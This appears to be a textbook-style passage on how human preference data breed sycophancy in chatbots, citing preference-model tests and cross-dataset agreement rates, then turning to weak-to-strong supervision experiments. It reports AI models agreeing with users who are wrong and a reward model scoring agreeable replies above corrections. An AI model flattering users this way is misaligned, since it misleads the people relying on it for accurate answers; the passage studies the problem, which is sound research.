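Human preference data contain their own systematic error. Chatbots tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 human choices between pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choice, holding the others fixed.

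Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify a small preference. Suppose raters choose an agreeable reply over an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. By the earlier post-training formula, with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply over the other by (0.56/0.44)^10, or about 11.

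Sharma and colleagues also tested the model that scored replies during the training of Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more ratings of the same kind might not remove the error.

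But users are often right, so agreement is not always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong in three datasets. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
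|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, comes from cases where agreeing is reasonable. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, the preference is strongest when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. The raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred disagreement in such cases. The error therefore depends on who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

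### Whether human errors are easier to copy

Most experiments on weak supervisors use the errors of small models. Human errors may be easier to copy, because base models learn to predict human writing during pretraining. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their results too optimistic, and the near-total failure when the question included the supervisor's verdict suggests how large the effect could be.

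Some human errors could also be harder to copy. A tired rater, for example, may make a mistake that nothing in the question predicts.

Burns and colleagues' students may have done well partly by reproducing good human answers, because web text probably contained answers to many of the test questions. A model with abilities beyond people's would have no such examples. To check this, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise networks pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A student based on one of these networks reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it was trained on the original labels. The student therefore recovered about 42% of the gap without having seen class labels in pretraining, although its supervisor was still a network rather than a person.

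They also suggest having third graders, aged about eight or nine, supervise the strongest available models. The labels would contain human errors, but adults could still check the answers.
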